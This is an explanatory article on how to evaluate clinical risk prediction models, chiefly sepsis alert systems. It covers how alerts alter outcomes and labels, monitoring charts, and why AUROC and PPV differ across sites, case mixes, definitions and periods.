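A team needs an accurate estimate of how much the treatment lowers the risk, from a trial or from a careful comparison of treated and untreated patients. Ansari and colleagues expect that one estimate will usually be enough, because a drug's effect does not depend on the model. But alerts may lead clinicians to treat patients earlier or to treat milder cases, and either change could affect how much the treatment helps.

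The hardest part is unmeasured confounding, which arises when doctors choose whom to treat using information that the records do not contain. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a naive comparison can make a good treatment look useless. In the simplest case, where the bias in the estimated effect is the same before and after go-live, the size of the resulting error is

error in PPV = bias in the treatment effect × increase in the share treated / *P*(*A*).

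If a team estimates that treatment lowers the risk by 15 points when the true figure is 20, the corrected PPV in the example is 35% instead of 40%. If the team finds no effect, it makes no correction and the PPV stays at 20%. The error is small when the model prompts few extra treatments. Ansari and colleagues give the example of transfers to an intensive care unit that is always full, where a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many.

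The simulations do not test this assumption. Real doctors look at the patient as well as the chart, but the simulated clinicians in all four scenarios gave no weight to information that only they could see, so no hidden reason for treatment could distort the estimate.

**The model must affect care only through its alerts.** A doctor who sees no alert may feel reassured and wait. Suppose this raises the number of events among the 900 patients without an alert from 18 to 27. The NPV falls to 97%, and the overall event rate is 4.7%. Even if the team knows the model's true effect is −0.011, the formula gives a PPV of 31% and a sensitivity of 53%, instead of 40% and 69%. Hospitals that display the score itself run a similar risk, because a doctor may act on a score just below the threshold.

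In two of the four simulated scenarios, clinicians became less likely to treat patients without an alert. The corrected figures still tracked the true ones, so the method may tolerate some departure from the assumption. It would be unwise to rely on that at a hospital where staff have begun to assume that patients without an alert are fine.

The assumption also limits what a team can learn about other thresholds. Ansari and colleagues construct the whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, by repeating the calculation at each threshold. This is reasonable below the live threshold. Above it, the patients counted as having no alert include some who triggered one and received treatment, so the group's outcomes are no longer those of patients who triggered no alert.

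**The method allows only one prediction per patient or hospital stay**, and the outcome must be yes-or-no. It suits a readmission score calculated at discharge, but Epic's sepsis model produces a score every 15 minutes and BEACON, the Bern intensive care model, every five minutes. A team could reduce each stay to one score at a fixed time, such as arrival on the ward, but it would then learn nothing about later alerts. Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions to future work, so for the sepsis models in the earlier sections the correction is only a rough guide to the size of the distortion.

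### Four other ways to judge a live model

The most direct way to measure a model's performance without its alerts affecting patients' outcomes is to keep hiding some alerts. A hospital picks patients at random, runs the model on them as usual and does not show the result. Sjövall and Persson (2022) did this in a trial of 305 patients at Skåne University Hospital in Malmö, described in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*. The sepsis algorithm made predictions for all the patients, but these were hidden in the standard-care group.

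Withholding the model's output requires no model of the treatment effect and no assumption about why doctors treat some patients and not others. It works best before the model has become part of normal care, or when a hospital cannot switch it on everywhere at once. The SCREEN trial rolled out a sepsis alert in stages. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes 45 wards that all started with hidden alerts, with five more wards switching to visible alerts every two months. When a hospital withholds alerts by patient, a doctor who has seen them for some patients may start looking for the same signs in the others. Withholding by ward avoids this problem.

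Hiding alerts puts the patients they concern at risk. To estimate a PPV of 40% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 369 hidden alerts (0.4 × 0.6 / 0.0255², the formula from the silent run). If the hospital hides one alert in ten, that takes about 37,000 patients like those in the example. About 74 of the 369 patients, a fifth, would have an event that treatment after a visible alert could have prevented. Accepting a margin of 10 points reduces this to 92 hidden alerts and about 18 events. Hiding a useless model's alerts would harm no one, so the ethical objection to hiding alerts gets stronger as the evidence for the model improves. Ansari and colleagues make this point about models that have become the standard of care.

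*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) examines how many patients to hold out to get clean data for updating a model. Holding out too few gives a poor update, while holding out too many deprives patients of the model's guidance unnecessarily. The paper proves that with a well-chosen holdout size, the total loss from these two effects grows in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N*. A health system with eight times as many patients therefore has about four times the loss, or half as much per patient, so withholding the model's guidance is easier to justify across a large network than in one small hospital.

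A team can track whether fewer patients die or deteriorate, without measuring the model's accuracy. This measures what the hospital cares about, and it works best with a common, clearly defined outcome and a credible comparison group. However, the result can't be traced to the model. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may fail to improve because doctors distrust the alerts or have no effective treatment to give, and may improve because of the season or another change in care.

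A weak comparison group can make a model look more effective than it is. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study of a sepsis warning system in which mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours than among those whose teams did not. But teams probably respond faster when a patient is clearly infected or the shift is well staffed, and both can affect survival. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

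Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model's inputs to account for its effect can increase the mismatch between predictions and outcomes. In past records, patients who got antibiotics were usually sicker than those who did not, so a standard model learns to associate antibiotics with higher risk. It then raises its prediction for treated patients, even though the treatment lowers their real risk.

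Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed* that a model meant to prompt treatment should estimate the patient's risk if clinicians do not intervene. Training such a model requires causal inference methods, which compare treated and untreated patients while adjusting for the reasons doctors chose the treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a family of these models, called *prediction under intervention*. The approach works best for a team that is building a new model and has data from a randomised trial of the treatment, because doctors can then see what each option would do for the patient. It does little for a hospital that bought its model from a vendor, and with ordinary records it depends on the same untestable assumption about unmeasured confounding.

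Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitor only the patients who did not receive extra treatment, because extra treatment has not altered their outcomes. Their cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence that these patients' outcomes no longer fit the model's initial calibration, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit.

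Untreated patients are not typical, so the chart is valid only under one of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. The second is weaker, and a hospital is more likely to meet it. It allows doctors to use hidden information as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose doctors always treat the sickest of the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, and 30% of the rest have the event. The 30% is wrong for the whole group, but a rise from 30% to 40% would still be a sign that something has changed.

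The chart works best when some of the patients for whom the model is failing go untreated. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly no one below it. When patients' true risks shifted at both ends of the scale, this treatment pattern made little difference to when the alarm came. When they shifted mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because hardly any of those patients were left untreated. The chart also lost 30% of its statistical power (its chance of detecting the change) when doctors began to rely more on hidden information just as the model began to fail.

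The researchers replayed real records from the University of California, San Francisco, through a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the shift had begun that May. It could not identify the cause, but the researchers list several possible causes: new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus itself.

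Feng and colleagues' 2023 study compares six charts in simulations of a hospital readmission model, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. It also tests a naive chart that tracks the uncorrected PPV and NPV. When the model deteriorated for all patients, the naive chart raised an alarm fastest, but largely because the PPV had already dropped when the model went live. In other cases it was among the slowest. The most sensitive of the valid charts tested for groups of patients for whom the model's predictions were too extreme. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on records from patients randomly assigned to treatment, so it can be used without randomizing treatment. However, its statistic is hard to interpret, and a small group for which the model was badly calibrated from the start can trigger an alarm.

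Ansari and colleagues object that both sets of charts can signal a change without measuring its size. A team can combine the methods by running a chart continuously to learn when to look, then using the corrected PPV or a short period of withholding to measure how far performance has moved.

### How an alert changes the next score

These methods all deal with altered outcomes, but alerts can also change the inputs that the model reads next. In the Bern intensive care unit, Noori and colleagues compared lactate testing in the four hours after a BEACON alarm for circulatory failure with testing after randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same patients' stays. They counted only alarms that followed at least eight hours without one. A new lactate test was done in 74% of patients after an alarm and 60% otherwise. After adjusting for the time since the previous test, the hazard ratio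 was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), so at any given moment a new test was 1.84 times as likely after an alarm.

This does not prove that the alarms caused the tests, since the same deterioration could have led to both. The SCREEN trial provides stronger evidence that an alert can prompt tests because it assigned wards at random, though its alert was a different one, based on a simple bedside score. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports the results for 60,055 patients. In the 12 hours after an alert, patients on wards where staff could see it were 30% more likely to have a lactate test and more than twice as likely to have an order for intravenous fluids. Those wards also had 15% lower 90-day in-hospital mortality. BEACON's alarms therefore plausibly prompted at least some of the extra tests.

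The extra tests matter because BEACON's predicted risk falls almost to zero as the last lactate result ages, even in patients heading for circulatory failure (see the first section). Together, the two findings suggest a feedback loop. An alarm prompts a test, and the fresh result helps keep the next scores high. A patient without an alarm goes longer without a test, so the score drifts down even if the patient is deteriorating. Noori and colleagues found each half of this loop in their records but did not test the loop as a whole.

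If alarms prompt clinicians to order tests whose results feed back into the model, a silent run and a live run of the same model use different inputs, since nobody orders a test in response to a hidden alarm. Sensitivity could then be higher in the live run than in the silent run for patients who trigger an early alarm, but no higher for other patients. A team can check for this by comparing the age of the key laboratory results at the time of each score, before and after go-live and with and without a recent alarm. Showing the age of the lactate result next to the score, or showing no score once the result is too old, would help the doctor at the bedside.

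### How an alert can create its own outcome

An alert can also help produce the outcome label that the team later uses to judge it. BEACON's label for circulatory failure requires a lactate above 2 mmol/L, together with either low blood pressure or a drug that supports the circulation. Patients can meet the lactate condition only if they are tested, so an alert that leads to a test gives them a new chance to count as a case. The second condition is even more circular, because starting the drug in response to the alert is enough to meet it.

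Sepsis-3 has the same weakness, because it requires a culture and antibiotics as well as a rise in the organ-failure score. Suppose the 68-year-old woman in the first section had been bleeding internally and had no infection. Her blood pressure could still have dropped and her organ-failure score risen. The 13:15 alert led her doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, so the database query would have recorded sepsis and counted the alert as correct. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that sepsis alerts were associated with higher adherence to each element of the sepsis bundle, the standard set of early tests and treatments. The results for blood cultures were less consistent when it analysed electronic and non-electronic alerts separately.

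Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have known a version of this problem for decades as verification bias. A positive test makes a patient more likely to get the biopsy that settles the diagnosis. Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an example from readmission models. A hospital may be quicker to readmit a patient from the emergency department because a model has already marked them as high risk.

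Alerts can raise the PPV by creating labels and lower it by preventing events, and these effects can cancel out. In the worked example, treatment cut the number of events among the 100 patients with alerts from 40 to 20. If another 20 of these patients met the definition only because the alert prompted cultures and antibiotics, the PPV in the records would be 40% again, and a team would see no change. Correcting only for the treatment effect would then overstate the PPV at 60%, because it would add back the 20 prevented events without removing the 20 labels that alerts created.

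A team can look for this by counting how often patients with and without alerts get the tests that the label depends on, and by recalculating the PPV with a label that doesn't depend on a doctor ordering a test, such as death or transfer to intensive care. That label is also imperfect, because doctors' decisions affect transfers. The most reliable check is for clinicians who cannot see the alerts to read a random sample of charts and judge who had the condition. The sample should include patients with and without alerts, and reviewers should look most closely at those whose first culture came after the alert.

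## Why can't models be ranked by scores from different patients or periods?

Scores from different sites can make the worse of two models look better. Wong and colleagues studied two versions of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. As the first section noted, version 2 did better at every site when both versions scored the same patients. But its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at another site, and version 1 reached 0.84 at its best site. A hospital that compared version 1's best score with version 2's Michigan score would therefore keep version 1.

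Logs can produce a false ranking like this one when they differ in event rate, case mix (which patients the model scores and how varied their risks are), outcome definition, unit of analysis or calendar period.

### Event rate

Take a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 70 have the event, it produces 42 true alerts and 93 false ones, a PPV of 31%. If only 20 of the 1,000 have the event, it produces 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the PPV is 11%. In general,

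PPV = *S* × *p* / (*S* × *p* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *p*)),

where *S* is the sensitivity, *C* the specificity and *p* the event rate.

Differences in event rates can make a model look better where it discriminates worse. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, version 2 had a PPV of 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where 6.4% of visits involved sepsis, and 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 1.8% did. But the model discriminated better in Cleveland, with a specificity of 96% compared with 88% in Oregon, and an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.85. If sepsis had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon, the PPV there would have been about 50%.

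That last calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the event rate changes. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) includes code for this assumption and two others. When the example model moves from an event rate of 7% to one of 2%, its PPV falls from 31% to 11% if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and to 17% if the model's alerts and the other causes of the event all become rarer by the same odds ratio. If the predictive values stay constant, the PPV remains 31%, but this is impossible here because 3.2% of the patients without an alert would still have the event, which is more than the overall rate of 2%.

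A model's PPV can be lower in a group where the event is more common, because its specificity can be lower there too. In the three Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). With equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the PPV would have been much higher in the older one, but it was 13.7%, compared with 22.9% in the younger one. At the threshold of 25, the specificity was 99.2% for the younger patients and only 67.8% for the older ones. A team applying a published PPV to its own wards therefore needs the sensitivity and specificity for patients like its own, as well as the local event rate.

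### Case mix

In another invented example, two models are used to detect sepsis. Some cases are easy, such as an infection that is already obvious when the patient arrives, and some are hard, such as one that develops after a week in hospital. Model A flags more of both kinds than model B does.

| | Easy cases flagged | Hard cases flagged | Share of easy cases in its log | Sensitivity in its log | Sensitivity with half easy, half hard |
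|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 56% | 65% |
| Model B | 75% | 45% | 80% | 69% | 60% |

Model B appears to be 13 points better because its hospital had mostly easy cases. The last column removes this effect by *standardising*, which means applying each model's results for each patient group to the same mix of patients. Here 65% is the average of 80% and 50%.

Model A scores higher with any mix because it is better in both groups. When each model is better in one group, the mix determines which scores higher. Suppose model C flags 85% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, and model D flags 75% and 50%. If 80% of a hospital's cases are easy, C has the higher sensitivity, 77% to 70%. If only 20% are easy, D has the higher sensitivity, 55% to 53%. A team should therefore compare the models using the mix on its own wards.

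The four health systems show a similar pattern. Version 2's AUROC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two where fewer than half of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two where most did. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at finding infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital.

Differences are just as large within one health system. Dutta and colleagues reported these results for a single model at Mass General Brigham, over the same months and under the Sepsis-3 definition. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

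| Patients | Event rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Emergency visit, not admitted | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Admitted from emergency | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Admitted directly | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Triage category "less urgent" | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Triage category "immediate" | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The AUROC is higher for less urgent patients, but the AUPRC ranks the triage categories in the opposite order, largely because it rises with the event rate.

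The overall AUROC of 0.89 is also much higher than the 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who account for 74% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients without sepsis, 70% were emergency visitors who went home, so most of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC compare a sick inpatient with someone well enough to leave, and these are easy to tell apart. A hospital that logs every emergency visit could report an AUROC of 0.89 for this model, while one that logs only patients admitted from the emergency department would report 0.75.

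Dutta and colleagues call the underlying cause risk compression. On a ward or in intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal vital signs and a raised risk of sepsis, so the scores bunch together and are harder to rank. When the researchers judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis occurred within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

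The kind of prediction may also affect which measure changes with the case mix. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), a prognostic model, which predicts an effect from its causes, should keep its calibration in a new case mix, but its discrimination (the ability to rank patients, which AUROC measures) should change. A diagnostic model, which infers a disease from its symptoms, should keep its discrimination while its calibration changes. Sepsis models can use both kinds of information, since a fever can be an early sign of infection and old age raises the risk. Either measure could therefore change when a sepsis model is used on a different case mix.

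### Outcome definition

The three sepsis definitions described earlier from Mass General Brigham pick out different patients, and the same model scores differently depending on which definition is used.

| Definition | Event rate | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 (federal quality measure) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
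| Surveillance definition | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

The model has its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals trained it on. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the event rate, so the last column divides AUPRC by the event rate, which puts the definitions in the same order as AUROC does. A vendor that reports an AUROC of 0.94 under SEP-1 has not shown that its product is better than a rival with 0.89 under Sepsis-3, because the same model can get both scores.

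Studies that all use "Sepsis-3" may still define sepsis differently. They set the onset at different times and measure organ failure and infection in different ways. Tuttle and colleagues used qSOFA, a shorter bedside score, instead of SOFA. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, had no data on cultures, so it counted at least three days of antibiotics as a suspected infection.

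The same exclusion rule can also remove a different share of cases at each hospital. Epic advises against using version 2's scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues dropped patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. The reported sensitivity was 60% at both hospitals, but if the dropped patients count as misses, since the model gave no usable warning, it was about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

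### Unit of analysis

On the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, as noted in the first section. When Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting, which blocked further alerts for eight hours after each one, the figure dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that comes too soon to count as correct, and that muting then hides the alerts closer to onset.

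The per-patient figure is higher partly because it excludes any false alert that a patient with sepsis triggered more than eight hours before onset, but covers the whole stay for patients without sepsis. Those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so the model had little time to produce a false alert.

Length of stay has a large effect on a patient's highest score. If a healthy patient's score has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold in any given hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is 10% over five hours and 77% over 72 hours. But consecutive scores are similar, so the real effect is smaller.

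The same mechanism worked in the opposite direction in the Berlin study. Do and colleagues applied a neural network trained on American intensive care records to 40,132 admissions at the Charité and scored it in three ways.

- *Continuous evaluation* counted every hourly prediction, and asked whether sepsis followed within six hours. The AUROC was 0.67.
- *Fixed-horizon evaluation* took one prediction per patient, six hours before onset or before the end of the record. The AUROC was 0.61.
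- *Peak-score evaluation* took each patient's highest score. The AUROC was about the same as with continuous evaluation.

In the data used by Do and colleagues, patients without sepsis often had longer records than patients with sepsis, whose records stopped at onset. This inflated the highest scores of the patients without sepsis. Do and colleagues corrected this by matching each patient without sepsis to one with it, and cutting the first patient's record at the hour when the second's sepsis began. This raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.08. A performance score computed per patient can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how long patients without the event stay.

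Per-prediction AUROCs are not interchangeable either. For the same eight-hour horizon, Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84, far above Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62. But Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which is a stricter test than pooling all the predictions. At their hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were most common in the first two. Pooling raises a model's AUROC if its scores are higher when sepsis is common, even if it cannot tell apart two patients who arrived together. Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals also ran the version without local fitting, whereas Mass General Brigham had fitted its own, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method.

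Researchers disagree about whether to evaluate models per patient stay or per prediction. *Signatures of illness in children requiring unplanned intubation*, a study of a model for paediatric intensive care, argues that per-encounter AUROCs are artificially high because the highest score may have come long before or after the diagnosis. Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation because it resembles the way staff monitor patients, although they accept peak scores if the lengths of stay match. Tuttle and colleagues object that the per-patient AUROC does not correspond to any clinical decision, since it measures sensitivity over eight hours but specificity over a whole stay. They concede that per-prediction results depend on the analyst's choice of time windows and are harder to interpret, and they recommend reporting both.

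*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that a real alert would have changed the patient's care, so a past record after the first alert may not resemble what would have happened in live use. That is a reason to evaluate a model at its first alert for each patient. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) doubt that an AUROC is much use for planning an early warning system, because deterioration is so rare on any given patient-day.

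The choice between per-alert and per-patient figures should depend on what the alert triggers. If each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, the hospital needs the share of alerts that are correct. If an alert puts the patient on a watch list once for the whole stay, the per-patient figure fits the decision better. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case with a horizon of 12 hours, but four to eight with a horizon of the whole stay.

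The unit of evaluation can change which model scores higher, even on identical patients. In Berlin, the neural network scored higher than a simple logistic regression under almost every method, but the logistic regression did better under fixed-horizon evaluation without matched records.

Published studies differ in what they count as one case. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) reviewed 48 validations of early warning scores. Of these, 34 counted each patient's stay as one case, 12 counted each set of observations and two did both. The review gives the example of two studies that predicted death in hospital. A team from Google scored its model once per patient, at the start of the admission, and reported an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. Another team evaluated Britain's National Early Warning Score at every set of vital signs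 and reported 0.89 to 0.90. Because the two studies counted cases differently, these figures do not show which tool predicts death better.

### Is it the patients or the model?

When a model's AUROC is lower at a new hospital, the model may be wrong for those patients, or the patients may be harder to tell apart. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) uses two benchmarks to separate these causes. The paper uses the term *c-statistic*, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome.

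The *model-based c-statistic* is the value the model would reach at the new hospital if its predicted risks were exactly right. To calculate it, a team

1. takes the model's predicted risk for each patient at the new hospital;
2. ignores the real outcomes and draws an invented one for each patient with that probability, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the event in about 30% of draws;
3. calculates the c-statistic of the predictions against the invented outcomes;
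4. repeats the draws at least 100 times and averages the results.

Because the calculation assumes a perfect model, a difference between this value and the original hospital's c-statistic comes from case mix, while a difference between it and the observed c-statistic comes from the model.

The *refitted c-statistic* is the model's c-statistic after the team re-estimates the coefficients (the weights on its inputs) using the new hospital's patients. It is an upper limit on the c-statistic the model could reach there with the same inputs. If the observed c-statistic is well below it, the old weights do not suit the new patients.

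Nieboer and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from the patient's age, motor response and pupil reactions. The model's c-statistic was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of these studies, listed with the researchers' labels, illustrate how to read the benchmarks.

| Study | Observed | Model-based | Refitted | Reading |
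|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | The patients were more alike; the model was fine |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | The patients were more varied, so the model should have done better; its weights were wrong |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | The inputs predicted death more strongly than the model assumed |

The observed c-statistics for SLIN and HIT II are almost the same, but a hospital should keep the model in one case and refit it in the other. An unchanged c-statistic can also mislead. In one of their simulations, it was 0.92 at both the old and the new site, but the model-based value at the new site was 0.96. The new patients were more varied, which should have raised the c-statistic, but the model's input was a weaker predictor there, which cancelled the gain. A permutation test, which looks only for a change in the c-statistic, detected a problem in only 1% to 3% of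 these simulated samples. The refitted c-statistic did not reveal the problem either, because refitting a model with a single input does not change how it ranks patients.

De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, tested a model of recovery after bleeding around the brain on 14 sets of patients, each time fitting it to the other 13. The c-statistic ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so a single validation reveals little about how the model will perform on other patients. In the worst set, the model-based value, which is the c-statistic expected for those patients if the model's predictions were correct, was 0.78. They attributed the gap from 0.52 to case mix, but the model-based value already accounts for case mix, so the gap is better evidence that the model failed on that set. The calibration slope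 there was 0.10, which also suggests failure, since a model whose predictions match the outcomes would have a slope of 1.

Both benchmarks need more than a published AUROC. The model-based value requires predicted risks. Epic's sepsis score is not a risk, so a team would first have to convert it to one using records from the hospital where the original AUROC was measured. Refitting requires the model's inputs and a way to retrain it, which a vendor may not allow.

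### Reweighting to a common population

The half-and-half standardisation used one feature with two values, but real patients differ in age, diagnoses, vital signs and much else. *Reweighting* extends the idea to these differences by counting each logged patient more or less heavily, so that the log resembles a target population.

In model A's log, 20% of the cases are easy and the target is 50%, so each easy case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each hard case a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The weighted sensitivity is again 65%. When there are many features, a team trains a second model to estimate the probability that a patient with given features comes from the target population rather than from the log, and computes the weight from that probability.

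Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, work out when data from one hospital can be used to estimate a model's error at another. The method needs inputs and outcomes from the hospital where the model ran, but only inputs from the target hospital. A team could estimate how a competitor's model would perform on its own wards before collecting any outcomes there. The model under test does not have to be correctly specified. The features that matter most are *prediction error modifiers*, those that make the model's errors larger in some patients than in others. If a model works equally well at every age, the two hospitals can differ in age without biasing the estimate of its error.

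*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) extends this to sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC, and offers two alternatives to using weights alone. The first uses an outcome model to estimate each target patient's chance of having the event, then calculates the sensitivity from those estimates. The second, a *doubly robust* method, combines the outcome model with the weights and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. The team can use the same approach to choose an alert threshold for the target hospital.

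All of these methods need two conditions. The first is that patients with the same features have the same chance of the event in both places, which fails if the hospitals define sepsis differently or if one of them treats patients in response to alerts. The second is *overlap*: every kind of patient in the target population must also appear in the log. For example, overlap fails between IHAST and HHU, two of the 14 studies in the bleeding data. IHAST enrolled nobody in the two most severe grades, which made up 78% of HHU's patients, so no weighting of IHAST's patients could show how the model performs on most of HHU's.

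Near-failures are harder to notice because the calculation still returns a number. If only 10 of 1,000 logged cases are easy, but half of the target's cases are easy, each easy case gets a weight of 50, and ten patients determine half of the result. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights, gives about 40, so the 1,000 cases provide roughly as much information as 40 unweighted ones. For model A's log, the same formula gives 640 per 1,000. A team should calculate the effective sample size before trusting a reweighted score.

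Weights can be wrong even when the overlap is good. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighting can perform poorly if the model that produces the weights is badly estimated. Reweighting also can't adjust for a feature missing from the log, such as how ill the patient looked to the nurse. It also needs individual patient records, which hospitals often don't share. Wong and colleagues, for example, pooled results from their four health systems without sharing any patient data.

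Reweighting can help explain a difference in scores as well as correct it. In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*, de Jong and colleagues propose standardising the c-statistic with these weights when combining data from many studies. If the differences between studies shrink after weighting, they came from the patients, and revising the model for each site would bring little benefit.

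### Calendar time

Two logs from the same hospital can differ because they cover different months, and few published comparisons take this into account. In Wong and colleagues' study, Emory's log covered August and September 2024, while Michigan's ran from November 2024 to March 2025. A winter log contains more patients with flu and pneumonia. Version 2's AUROC was 0.90 at Emory and 0.82 at Michigan, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of that gap, if any, comes from the season. Logs covering all twelve months at each site would remove the problem.

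Changes in coding can alter measured mortality even when patients fare no differently. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a campaign to improve sepsis care may lead staff to recognise and code milder cases, which are seldom fatal. For example, suppose 20 of 100 coded patients die in one year. If the next year is the same except that the hospital also codes 50 mild cases, one of whom dies, mortality drops from 20% to 14% although no patient fared better.

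A new treatment that prevents the event lowers the event rate. If a new drug halved the rate in the first example from 7% to 3.5%, the PPV would drop from 31% to 18% even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A candidate model tested after the drug arrived would look worse than a current model tested beforehand.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed both the event rate and the case mix. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected tests of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death. At the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.80 in both patients with COVID-19 and other patients, but 20.6% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the others. If sensitivity were 60% and specificity 90% in both groups, the PPV would be 61% for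 the COVID-19 patients and 21% for the others. The AUROC also varied among studies of COVID-19 patients, with two others reporting 0.79 and 0.63.

Model performance does not always change over time. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues calculated weekly AUROCs from March to August 2024 and found no drift, although their log covered no autumn and hardly any winter. Michigan's *C. difficile* model, described earlier, also maintained its performance through a pandemic year. A later section explains how to tell whether a model has deteriorated.

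### How much published scores vary by site

Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients. For each of the five tools with more than one study, the table gives the range of AUROCs across hospitals or patient groups, the pooled average and the figure Epic reports.

| Epic tool | Sites or groups | Range | Pooled | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 15 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
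| Sepsis model, version 1 | 11 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

For every tool, at least 93% of the variation between results was not due to chance. Some of it comes from patients unlike those the tool was built for. The readmission model's 0.51, for instance, comes from people receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. But results also varied among similar hospitals. The same sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, and was lowest at the two where 12% of patients developed sepsis. The deterioration index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven Yale New Haven hospitals. A rival product with an AUROC of 0.80 would look better than the index at some of those hospitals and worse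 at others.

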